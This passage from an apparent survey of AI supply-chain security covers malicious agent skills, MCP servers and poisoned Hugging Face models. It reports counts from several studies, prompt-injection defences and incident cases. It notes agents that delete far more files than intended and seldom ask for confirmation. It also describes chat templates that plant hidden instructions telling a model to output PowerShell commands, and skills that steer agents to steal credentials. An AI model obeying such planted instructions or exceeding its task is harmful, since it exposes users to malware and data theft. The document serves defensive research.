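The search is more useful as a guide to which settings are risky. Of the successful configurations, 68.7% included a change to the heartbeat file. Agents running scheduled jobs seldom asked the user for confirmation. They also sometimes interpreted vague instructions in the most extreme way, for example by deleting far more files than the user intended. In a test on 100 of the skills, the agent carried out only 1.3% of the harmful actions when the researchers asked for them directly. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because nobody has made a harmful request.

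The developer's Git skill carries the same risk even if its author is honest. If the developer asks the agent to tidy up her changes, meaning their formatting, the agent might discard unfinished work that she hasn't saved elsewhere. It wouldn't need to ask first, because the skill's permission to run Git commands includes the one that discards changes.

Two skills that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, give the example of one skill that loads passwords and keys from a settings file and another that sends data to a web address. If an agent uses both for one task, the second can send out what the first loaded. The researchers selected 560 pairs from 4,000 public skills whose combined abilities would allow a particular kind of harm. With ordinary task prompts and unmodified skills, 17.0% of these pairs caused the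 harm. For randomly chosen pairs, the rate was 3.1%, which is probably closer to what a user would encounter by accident.

An attacker can make such combinations much more dangerous with small edits. The researchers adjusted the instructions in both skills, typically by adding about 40 tokens, and the rate for the selected pairs rose to 52.3%. Most of the edited skills still passed security checks individually.

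### Defences inside the agent

The simplest defence is a rule in the system message. Schmotz and colleagues tested such a rule against the context-dependent instructions on three models. Forbidding the harmful action cut the attack success rate from 46.8% to 26.1%. If the attacker also controlled a sentence in the skill's description, the rate with the rule was 43.7%, close to the 46.8% measured with neither the rule nor the sentence.

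In another test, a rule explicitly permitted the action, so following the skill was correct. The agents did so only 43.1% of the time, slightly less than with no rule. Models that screened skills before use detected most of the altered skills and approved at least 88% of the clean ones, but many of the models also rejected instructions that the company's policy allowed.

Rules may help even less on the small models that people run on laptops. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a warning on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a harmful instruction hidden in a text the model had to summarise. With the warning, the estimated chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%. These figures come from small samples, and the model is old and unusually small, so they are weak evidence about the developer's assistant.

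A stricter approach separates instructions from data. CaMeL, one such defence, has the agent plan its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside material, so that material can't change the plan. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with other defences against prompt injection in general. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. With a smaller classifier, 7.5% of attacks also succeeded, but the agent completed only 40% of its tasks. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the difference between CaMeL and PromptArmor may be just two attacks.

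CaMeL's method is also a poor fit for skills. A user installs a skill because it contains instructions that her own request leaves out. If the agent ignores those instructions, the skill is useless, but if the agent includes them in its plan, it may include harmful ones too.

Confirmation prompts avoid this problem by leaving the decision to the user. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* includes human approval in its proposed design but doesn't test it with a real model. The attacks on MCP tools suggest that approval would work best when the prompt shows the exact recipient, file or command, because the tool's name may be what the user expects even during an attack. The developer could get such prompts by removing her skill's prior approval for Git, but she would then have to confirm routine commands too.

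## Counts of risky and malicious contributions

Experiments show what a malicious contribution can do to someone who installs it, but not how likely anyone is to install one. Several research groups have scanned model hubs and plugin registries to find out. Their headline figures for the share of skills that are risky or malicious range from 0.16% to 70%, largely because they counted different things.

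A vulnerable contribution has a flaw that someone could exploit. An over-privileged one can do more than its task requires. A malicious one contains something its author put there to cause harm. The Git skill in the running example is over-privileged because it is allowed to run any Git command but only needs to tidy and submit changes. It would also be vulnerable if it fetched instructions from a web page that an attacker could edit. Researchers can find flaws and permissions in the files, but they have to infer whether the author meant harm.

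### Custom code on model hubs

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories on five hubs that contain Python code for loading a model.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

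On most hubs, a repository counted if it had the tag `custom_code` or a file with a name that loaders look for, such as `hubconf.py` or a name beginning with `modeling_`. The rule is broad enough to include `__init__.py`, a very common file in Python projects, so some of these repositories may contain code that the model doesn't need. The researchers counted every repository on OpenMMLab, a small collection of vision models with its own loading library, so its 100% is a result of the method.

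The hubs also overlap, so adding up the table's third column would probably count some models twice. In August 2024, users and the platform created 3,863 repositories with custom code on OpenCSG, far more than in a normal month. The researchers attribute the jump to a new feature for copying repositories from other sites.

The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. Almost two-thirds of the site's custom-code repositories are for text generation, so the share of language models with custom code may be higher than the 1.74% for all models.

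### What the warnings in that code mean

Many files in a repository, such as training scripts, old versions and small utilities, never run when a user loads the model. Warnings about them would exaggerate the danger, so Siddiq and colleagues traced imports and function calls (a reachability analysis) and looked for faults only in the 67,009 Python files they reached this way, about half of the total.

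If `modeling_x.py` imports `attention.py`, which calls a function in `utils.py`, the analysis keeps all three files. It drops `train.py`, which none of them uses, even if that file contains a password.

The researchers then ran four scanning tools. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for insecure code, while YARA compares files with known patterns, many of them taken from malware. The table shows the results for Hugging Face's 36,697 repositories with custom code.

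| Tool | Repositories with a warning | Most common warning | Share of that tool's warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | An `assert` statement | 78% |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | Use of NumPy in PyTorch code | 42% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | A comparison whose timing could reveal a secret | 98% |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | A match with a 3D drawing format | 83% |

An `assert` statement stops a program if a condition is false. Bandit warns about these statements because Python has a mode that skips them, so they are a poor way to enforce a security rule. In model code, they more often check that two arrays have compatible shapes. Skipping such a check might cause an error or a bad answer but would rarely help an attacker.

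CodeQL's most common warning concerns a real type of attack, in which an attacker measures how long a program takes to check a password. If the program checks one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, the attacker can work out how many characters were right. Siddiq and colleagues take the 34,132 warnings on Hugging Face as a sign of poor security habits. The warnings could also come from confusion over the word "token", which means a secret key in most software but a piece of text in a language model. A tool that recognises secrets by their names could easily confuse the two.

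YARA's most common match was a 3D drawing format, with 24,778 matches. The researchers were scanning Python code, so YARA almost certainly misidentified the file type. The next most common matches were for code that checks whether it is running on a virtual machine. Malware runs this check to avoid analysis, but some ordinary software runs it too. The researchers treat YARA's results as signs of unusual content, not as clear evidence of malware.

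Some of the less frequent warnings are more serious. Semgrep found 1,557 uses of pickle with PyTorch and 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Bandit found 3,803 downloads from Hugging Face that its rules classify as unsafe. An attacker who controlled the pickle file, the text or the downloaded repository might be able to run commands through this code, even if the code's author was honest. These are possible vulnerabilities, and the study does not report a rate of malicious repositories.

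### Malicious files on Hugging Face

Researchers have found malicious models on the hub for years. MalHug, a detection system described in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al., 2024), found 91 malicious models among about 705,000, or roughly 129 per million. It looked mainly for pickle files that run code and for malicious dataset-loading scripts.

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. He found five malicious GGUF models, published by two accounts. The rate is:

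5 ÷ 3,273,389 ≈ 0.0000015, or about 1.5 per million

The two scans looked for different things, so their results don't show that Hugging Face had become almost a hundred times safer since MalHug. Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious instructions in a chat template and for data hidden in a GGUF file. According to 黃, it can check a file's beginning and end without downloading the whole model. It would miss a malicious Python file or a backdoor in the weights.

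The rate also depends on the denominator. Most repositories on Hugging Face contain no GGUF file, so they couldn't have contained a malicious GGUF model. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files in April 2026, and dividing by that number instead gives about 28 per million. The hub probably had more GGUF repositories by November, so the true figure for that month is likely somewhat lower.

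A scan on one day also misses anything the hub has already deleted. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository whose Python loader fetched password-stealing malware (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Hugging Face removed the repository, so it could not appear in a November count even if the scan had covered Python files.

That repository had over 200,000 recorded downloads, while Düzgün's five models had 2,428 in total by 27 November. The number of malicious repositories is therefore a poor measure of how many people are at risk. Downloads are also an imperfect measure, because one person can download a file several times and many people never run the files they download. According to 黃, the five models' total had risen to 2,807 by 29 November, when Hugging Face removed them. Some of the later downloads may have come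 from people investigating the attack.

### Vulnerable and malicious skills

Registries of skills are much smaller than Hugging Face, but researchers have found risks in a far larger share of their contents. For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp, two registries that list skills published elsewhere. After removing duplicates, deleted skills, very short ones and those not in English, they had 31,132. Their scanner searched each skill's text and scripts for 14 risky patterns and found at least one in 8,126 skills, or 26.1%.

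The paper's definition of a vulnerability includes deliberate attacks, careless programming and habits that might enable harm. A skill that steals passwords counts, and so does one that installs a software package without specifying its version. The scanner can't reliably distinguish attacks from mistakes. It flagged 67.4% of skills for security testing, many of them presumably for doing what their users want.

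A narrower group, 5.2% of the skills, had a high-severity pattern, which the researchers consider a strong sign of malicious intent. However, they set each pattern's severity in advance, regardless of the skill it appeared in. For example, they rate deliberately scrambled code as high-severity whether it hides an attack or protects a trade secret.

The paper also reports that skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have a vulnerability as text-only skills, but this figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood. If 24% of text-only skills had a vulnerability, an odds ratio of 2.12 would mean that about 40% of skills with scripts did, which is about 1.7 times the text-only rate.

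Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, came closer to counting attacks. They work at Snyk, a security company that publishes the scanner they used. They analysed 3,984 skills in early February 2026, mainly from a historical copy of ClawHub, and found at least one critical problem in 534 of them (13.4%). They define a critical problem as malicious code, a hidden or deceptive instruction, or a suspicious download.

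Suspicious downloads made up the largest group, at 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. The scanner gives this warning when a skill downloads something from, for example, an unknown website or an unfamiliar GitHub user. The download could be malware or a legitimate but obscure program.

The researchers confirmed by hand that 76 of the 3,984 skills (1.9%) were malicious. They didn't have time to review every flagged skill, so there were probably more. They also counted a malicious skill again if someone republished it under a new name, so the number of distinct attacks was smaller. They found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on another registry, Skills.sh, but that sample is too small and selective to show that the registry is safer.

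### Running skills to confirm an attack

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, used a stricter test on a much larger collection. They gathered 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp in January 2026 and reduced them in three stages:

1. A search for suspicious patterns, with help from a language model, selected 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these several times in a closed-off environment containing fake passwords and keys. They recorded its files, commands and network connections. In 762 cases, they saw a warning sign, such as a fake key leaving the machine.
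3. Two researchers separately reviewed the 762 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The 157 skills are 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 skills that had shown a warning sign were harmless tools, such as password managers, that had a reason to behave as they did. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The true number was probably higher. The researchers re-examined 413 skills, a tenth of those that had looked suspicious but hadn't been confirmed as malicious. They judged 1.9% of these to be attacks that the test had missed. If the same rate held for the rest, there would be about 80 more malicious skills, raising the malicious share to 0.24%.

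A larger uncertainty is that 93.2% of the re-examined skills contained what the paper calls dormant triggers, which did not activate during the 60-second test. A dormant trigger isn't proof of an attack, but at that rate the collection would contain about 3,850 such skills, so the result depends heavily on how many of them are harmless. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills in which the initial search had found nothing. They call their count of 157 a lower bound.

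The written instructions contained 84.2% of the individual problems that the researchers labelled in the malicious skills, while program code contained only 8.5%. Searching only the scripts would have missed most of the problems.

### Checking skills against their repositories

A skill that reads private keys looks alarming by itself but sensible in a project for managing servers. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing the surrounding project changes how risky a skill appears. They collected 238,180 different skills from three registries and GitHub, the largest collection in any of these studies.

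The researchers re-examined only a small part of the data. Two scanners both flagged 8,153 cases as suspicious, each consisting of a skill and the repository that contained it. The researchers left out ClawHub's skills, which have no GitHub repository to compare, and skills in a repository's top folder. They drew 3,000 of the remaining cases at random and could download the repositories for 2,887.

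A language model then compared each skill with the project's description and some of its code. Only 15 cases remained suspicious, which is 0.52% of the re-examined cases. Two scanners had already flagged these cases, so the figure is not the share of all skills that are malicious. Even if the same rate held for all 8,153, only about 42 would remain suspicious.

This is good evidence that most of the scanners' alarms had innocent explanations, but weaker evidence that malicious skills are rare. The 15 cases include only repositories that looked suspicious as a whole, so the count might miss a malicious skill that an attacker added to an honest project or hid in a convincing project of their own. The model also read at most 100 lines from each of three code files. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless, but finding zero harmful repositories in 18 is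 compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

Holzbauer and colleagues also found a weakness that no scan of a skill's files would reveal. Skills.sh and another registry, SkillsDirectory, send users to GitHub for the files. If a skill's author changes their GitHub username, a stranger may be able to register the old name and publish something else at the same address. The researchers found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories with this problem. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. They tested only repositories with at least five stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), so there may be others. They kept the old usernames so that nobody else could take them.

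### MCP servers

Far fewer counts exist for MCP servers. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite early research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5%, but they don't say how many servers were examined. The 7.2% is lower than the 26.1% they found for skills, although the studies may have defined a vulnerability differently.

MCP servers are also harder to count than skills. A skill's files have to reach the user's machine, so researchers can download them too. An MCP server can run on its owner's machine, where outsiders can see its tool descriptions and results but not its code. Scans of published source code miss these servers.

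### Why the percentages differ

The table puts the main results for skills together.

| Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp | Any risky pattern | 26.1% |
| The same 31,132 | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| 3,984, mainly from ClawHub | A critical problem | 13.4% |
| The same 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp | Malicious, confirmed by running and by hand | 0.16% |
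| 2,887 already flagged by two scanners | Still suspicious in context | 0.52% |

The estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions. The 26.1% and 0.16% figures come from the same two registries, a month apart, and are compatible because the first includes careless choices of software package, while the second includes only harmful behaviour that two people have confirmed.

Whether a warning is a false alarm also depends on whether the count is of risky skills or malicious ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their scanner on skills that people had labelled. Of its warnings, 86.7% were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of vulnerable skills is 26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825, or 27.4%, so the false alarms and missed skills nearly cancel. But a correct warning about a risky pattern can still be a false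 alarm about malice. For example, an honest author may write a skill that collects passwords to test a company's defences.

The results also depend on whether removed skills are counted. The historical copy of ClawHub included skills that the registry had since deleted, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues had to exclude 7,353 skills because their repositories were gone. They acknowledge that registries and users probably remove malicious skills more often than harmless ones. If 10% of the missing skills had a high-severity pattern, including them would raise the share of skills with such a pattern from 5.2% to about 6.1%. The use of a historical copy may be one reason confirmed attacks were about twelve times as common in the ClawHub study as among the 98,380 skills.

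A few prolific publishers can also dominate a count. One attacker produced about 85 (54.1%) of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. Counting that attacker's skills as a single case would leave 73, and the rate would fall by more than half. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a publisher with more than 40 malicious skills that followed the same pattern. The percentage can change in a week when such a publisher is active or a registry deletes its account, even if the number of attackers stays the same.

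The share flagged also depends on whether skills or repositories are counted. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data from Skills.sh, 19.3% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill. If each skill had an independent 19.3% chance of being flagged, a repository with three skills would have a 1 − 0.807³, or 47%, chance of containing at least one flagged skill. A large repository can therefore look worse than a small one just because it has more skills.

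The registries' contents differ too. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 12% to 16% on the other sites. ClawHub's skills might therefore trigger more warnings about code even if its contributors were as honest as those on the other sites.

### Malice and exposure measured separately

In an October 2026 study, Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills, 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. A language model read all of each skill's files and scored the skill separately for malice and for exposure, meaning how much damage the skill could do with the access it uses. An agent then ran nearly every skill in an isolated environment.

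The researchers found at least one consequential ability, such as running commands or reading files, in 4,431 skills (70.2%). They classed 3,089 (49.0%) as risky because they had a raised exposure score or a specific problem in their files. They judged only 338 (5.4%) suspicious or malicious. The next table compares the two scores.

| Judgement of intent | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
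|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of malice. A registry that removed every suspicious or malicious skill would still offer four-fifths of the most powerful ones. A benign skill with this much access can do serious damage if the agent misunderstands an instruction, or if an attacker takes over a package that the skill installs. Of the 2,871 skills that listed outside packages or similar dependencies, 99% did not fix the version of at least one.

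The researchers found 776 skills (12.3%) whose authority seemed to extend beyond their task, which is the closest figure to a count of over-privileged skills. The 70.2% also includes skills that need powerful abilities, such as one that backs up photographs and has to read files and use the network. Only 770 skills listed tools to use without confirmation. The researchers compared these lists with the abilities they found in the skills' files, and 304 of the lists (39%) included something that the skill didn't appear to need. The developer's Git skill would probably belong in this group.

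The 5.4% rate for malice is close to the 5.2% of skills in which Liu, Wang and colleagues found high-severity patterns. Pandey and colleagues treat the agreement as weak support for their figure. Both figures come mainly from automatic judgements, and neither study confirmed its flagged skills individually. About a third of the skills with any sign of malice were openly published hacking tools. Counting those is a policy choice, and excluding them would lower the rate to somewhat under 4%.

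The scores have other limits. Pandey and colleagues' scanner comes from Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors, and nobody outside has evaluated it. The team hadn't finished manually reviewing the flagged skills, so it gives no false-alarm rate. A second scan of 89 skills gave 84% of them the same verdict. The researchers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had labeled benign and found no missed attacks. They calculate that this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.1%, or up to 125 malicious skills among the 5,971 labeled benign.

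They also chose moderately popular skills, leaving out the best-known and the unused ones, so their percentages don't describe either registry as a whole. ClawHub's results show how much selection can matter. Of the first 862 ClawHub skills studied, 6.3% showed signs of malice. The figure fell to 3.6% after the researchers added 1,500 more, chosen by number of downloads, though the registry hadn't necessarily become safer.

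On ClawHub, the share of risky skills rose from 62.4% in the least downloaded group to 69.6% in the most downloaded, probably because people prefer skills that can do more. The share with signs of malice fell from 4.6% to 2.0%, but on skillsmp it showed no clear trend with popularity. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts, and they saw many malicious skills reach significant download counts before ClawHub removed them.

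## Reports of actual attacks

Security companies have described several attacks in detail, including what the attacker published, what ran on users' machines and how the platform responded. Most of these attacks required the user to do something ordinary, such as load a model, run a set-up script or accept an update.

| Case | Made public | What had to happen on the user's side | Recorded downloads or installs |
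|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI models | February 2025 | Unpack a model file and open it with pickle | Unknown |
| Amazon Q extension | July 2025 | Update the extension | Nearly a million installs in all |
| postmark-mcp | September 2025 | Update the MCP server | About 1,500 a week |
| ClawHavoc skills | February 2026 | Follow a skill's set-up instructions | Unknown |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | May 2026 | Run a script named in the README | About 244,000, probably inflated |
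| Cloned skills on Skills.sh | August 2026 | Install a skill that later changed | 1.7 million for one family of skills |
| Fake Qwen2 models | October 2026 | Load a model with the remote-code flag on | Over 32,000 |
| Mir2k models | November 2026 | Paste a command that the model printed | 1,946 |
| timdedid models | November 2026 | Let an agent run commands | 482 |

### Malicious model files

ReversingLabs, which sells malware detection, reported two malicious models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. Both were PyTorch files whose pickle instructions started with harmful code. The code checked the operating system and then opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI because it got around Hugging Face's protections.

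Hugging Face checks pickle files with a program called Picklescan, which hadn't marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs thinks it missed them because the uploader had compressed the files in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP. Unusually, the files' pickle instructions also broke off with an error soon after the harmful code.

To test the effect of such an error, the researchers made a harmless pickle file that writes a line of text to disk, and Picklescan gave the expected warning. When they inserted one faulty byte just before the end, Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python still wrote the text because it had already run the preceding instructions when it reached the faulty byte.

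Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), screenshots of the repositories suggest that the models had been online for more than eight months.

It isn't clear that this was an attack. PyTorch's normal loading function can't open a 7z file, so a victim would have had to unpack the model first. The models didn't imitate anything popular, and one repository's name was a long row of zeros. Karlo Zanki, who analysed them for ReversingLabs, thought they looked like a trial of a new method. However, researchers at the security company JFrog say people who upload test models usually make them harmless, but these opened a working connection to a stranger's server.

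In March 2026, a repository called `lqc_model` offered what seemed to be a Qwen2 model but contained only a 10.2 kB pickle file that opened a reverse shell. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days (halaali198, 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not finished checking, and the hub removed the model after the report. The account's name, LQCTestingSpace, suggests that this may also have been an experiment. The security company Rapid7 describes a more clearly criminal use, in which attackers put pickle-based models on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that give them lasting control of a computer.

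### Imitation of a known publisher

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and masks personal details in text. On 7 May, HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter whose model card was an almost exact copy of OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was that the copy's instructions told users to run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS.

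The Python script began with decoy code that printed fake training results. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could replace it without touching the repository, and a scan of the repository's files couldn't have shown what would run.

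Neither weights-only loading nor leaving the remote-code flag off would have helped, since the user started the script herself.

In under 18 hours, the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns: a first name, surname and number, or an adjective, noun and number. The inflated numbers may have attracted real users by putting the repository at the top of the list. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many machines the program infected.

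Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a publisher called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. Five of the six had "GGUF" in their names, so they looked like the community copies that laptop users search for. The developer in the running example, who chose a GGUF copy from an account she didn't recognise, could have found one of them. Her one warning sign would have been the script, because the programs that run GGUF files open them directly and don't need a Python script from the repository.

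There is little evidence about who was responsible. The site that supplied the malware had also supplied a program that contacted a server used in an earlier attack on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. That attack installed ValleyRAT, which researchers associate only with the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox, according to The Hacker News (2026). HiddenLayer describes the two campaigns only as "possibly linked".

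The fake Qwen2 models of autumn 2026 provide much better evidence of actual victims. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises a report by Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker was apparently looking for people who use Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with powerful graphics cards.

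The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. If the user had turned on the remote-code flag, its Python code installed a cryptocurrency miner on the server. The miner posed as a Linux system process, restarted itself when stopped and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so deleting the miner wouldn't necessarily have secured the server.

By 28 October, that repository had 28,412 downloads, most of the campaign's total. Pluto Security warns that this isn't the number of infected servers. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which shows that the code ran on other people's machines, though the number of victims can't be calculated from it. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, probably in one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator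 noticed.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the file because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and this was an ordinary Python file that downloaded and started a program. Pluto Security found the first wave only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run models. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy from another account was still online.

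An attacker can also register a name that a real publisher has abandoned. In September 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported that Hugging Face had this weakness, which Holzbauer and colleagues later found in skills that depend on old GitHub names. In demonstrations, the Palo Alto researchers registered abandoned names and showed that a model uploaded under one of them could run code when someone deployed it through Google's or Microsoft's model catalogue.

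Some attackers use a hub only to post links. JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages meant for demonstrating models) that led to fake cheats for the game Roblox, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The Spaces sent visitors to GitHub and then to an outside site with instructions to paste a command that installed password-stealing malware. The attackers' GitHub accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces, but the attackers work in short waves and seem to expect removal within days.

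### Harmless first, harmful later

In November 2026, an account called Mir2k uploaded two GGUF models advertised as "uncensored", meaning with most of their tendency to refuse requests removed. Each file contained a Windows trojan called ollie after the last tensor. The models answered normally, and nothing in the first version would have started the trojan.

On 26 November, Mir2k changed both chat templates to include a hidden system message, in French, that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user pasted that line into a PowerShell window, it found the model file on disk, extracted the trojan and started it. Mir2k changed the templates again the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The first version of the command searched only the Downloads folder, and the second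 searched all of the user's folders, presumably because many programs keep models elsewhere.

The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and take data from cryptocurrency wallets. It also mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace, when the computer was idle. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. In one file, the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that scanners recognise. In the other, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it, as Düzgün explains.

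Accounts of the upload dates conflict. ThreatRoundup reports that Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) dates the two uploads to 22 and 24 November. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a repost from the Japanese news site Gigazine, dates them to 14 and 16 November. The later dates seem more likely because two accounts support them. ThreatRoundup also says that Mir2k created 14 repositories, so someone may have mistaken that number for a date. The models were online for two to four days before the templates changed if the later dates are right, or ten to twelve days if the earlier ones are.

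The accounts also differ on what early downloaders received. 黃 describes the first files as completely clean, but only their templates were clean. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November has the trojan on disk, without the instruction that would lead them to start it.

All five malicious models that Düzgün found, including three from another account, were online on 27 November. Faisal wrote the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, while 黃 dates their complete removal to 29 November. Either way, Hugging Face acted within about two days of Düzgün's report. Faisal reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the five made up about 22 per million.

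The three models from the other account, timdedid, contained no hidden program. Their template added a fake system directive whenever the user's message included "What is". The directive told an agent to download a script and run it in PowerShell. The script was on an ordinary company website that the attacker had apparently hacked. Düzgün couldn't recover the program the script would have installed. The design is close to the one Fogel and colleagues tested, but its trigger is so common that most users would set it off on the first day.

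This attack could have reached the developer in the running example if her laptop ran Windows and her agent could use PowerShell without asking. It might still have failed because the three models, all identical copies, had only 1.7 billion parameters, and in Fogel and colleagues' tests the smallest Llama model followed hidden instructions less reliably than larger ones. No published figures show how often timdedid's template worked.

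Twelve of Mir2k's 14 repositories were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release soon. The attacker could have filled them on release day, when many users would be searching for a copy.

Researchers at Zenity Labs found a similar approach among skills. On Skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, attackers had copied existing skills and published them under names easily confused with the originals. The copies did nothing harmful at first. Once the copies had many installs, the attackers added instructions telling the user's agent to collect passwords, cloud credentials and the private keys used to log in to servers, and send them to the attackers. The researchers also found hundreds of empty packages with reserved names.

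One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but that total includes repeat installs and doesn't show how many came after the change. Zenity Labs couldn't say how many people the attack harmed, although TechRadar headlined its article *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills the researchers identified. Removing a skill from a registry doesn't delete installed copies, so users have to delete those themselves.

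### Malicious plugins

ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw assistant, had a much larger wave of malicious skills in early 2026. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). The main campaign, which Koi Security named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of the malicious skills.

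The skills in that campaign had professional-looking documentation with a section called "Prerequisites", which told the user to install something else first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive containing a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On macOS, the user had to paste a script into the terminal, and it eventually installed Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Many people had bought Mac minis to run OpenClaw all day, which may explain the attackers' interest in Macs.

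The attackers chose names people were likely to search for. Some skills claimed to track cryptocurrency wallets, summarise YouTube videos or keep other skills up to date. Others had names that misspelled "ClawHub". The remaining malicious skills used other methods, such as hiding a reverse shell in code that otherwise worked, or sending the assistant's stored credentials to an outside site.

Koi Security found that 11.9% of the skills it audited were malicious, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 1.9% by hand at about the same time. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in method. The ClawHavoc skills all contacted the same server, so researchers who knew its address could quickly recognise hundreds of them.

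Later counts were higher. Acronis, another security company, found 575 malicious ClawHub skills from 13 accounts, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*. One account had published 334 of them and another 199. The Chinese security company Antiy later counted 1,184 malicious skills. The companies worked at different times and didn't necessarily count the same campaigns, so the rising totals don't show that the number of attackers grew.

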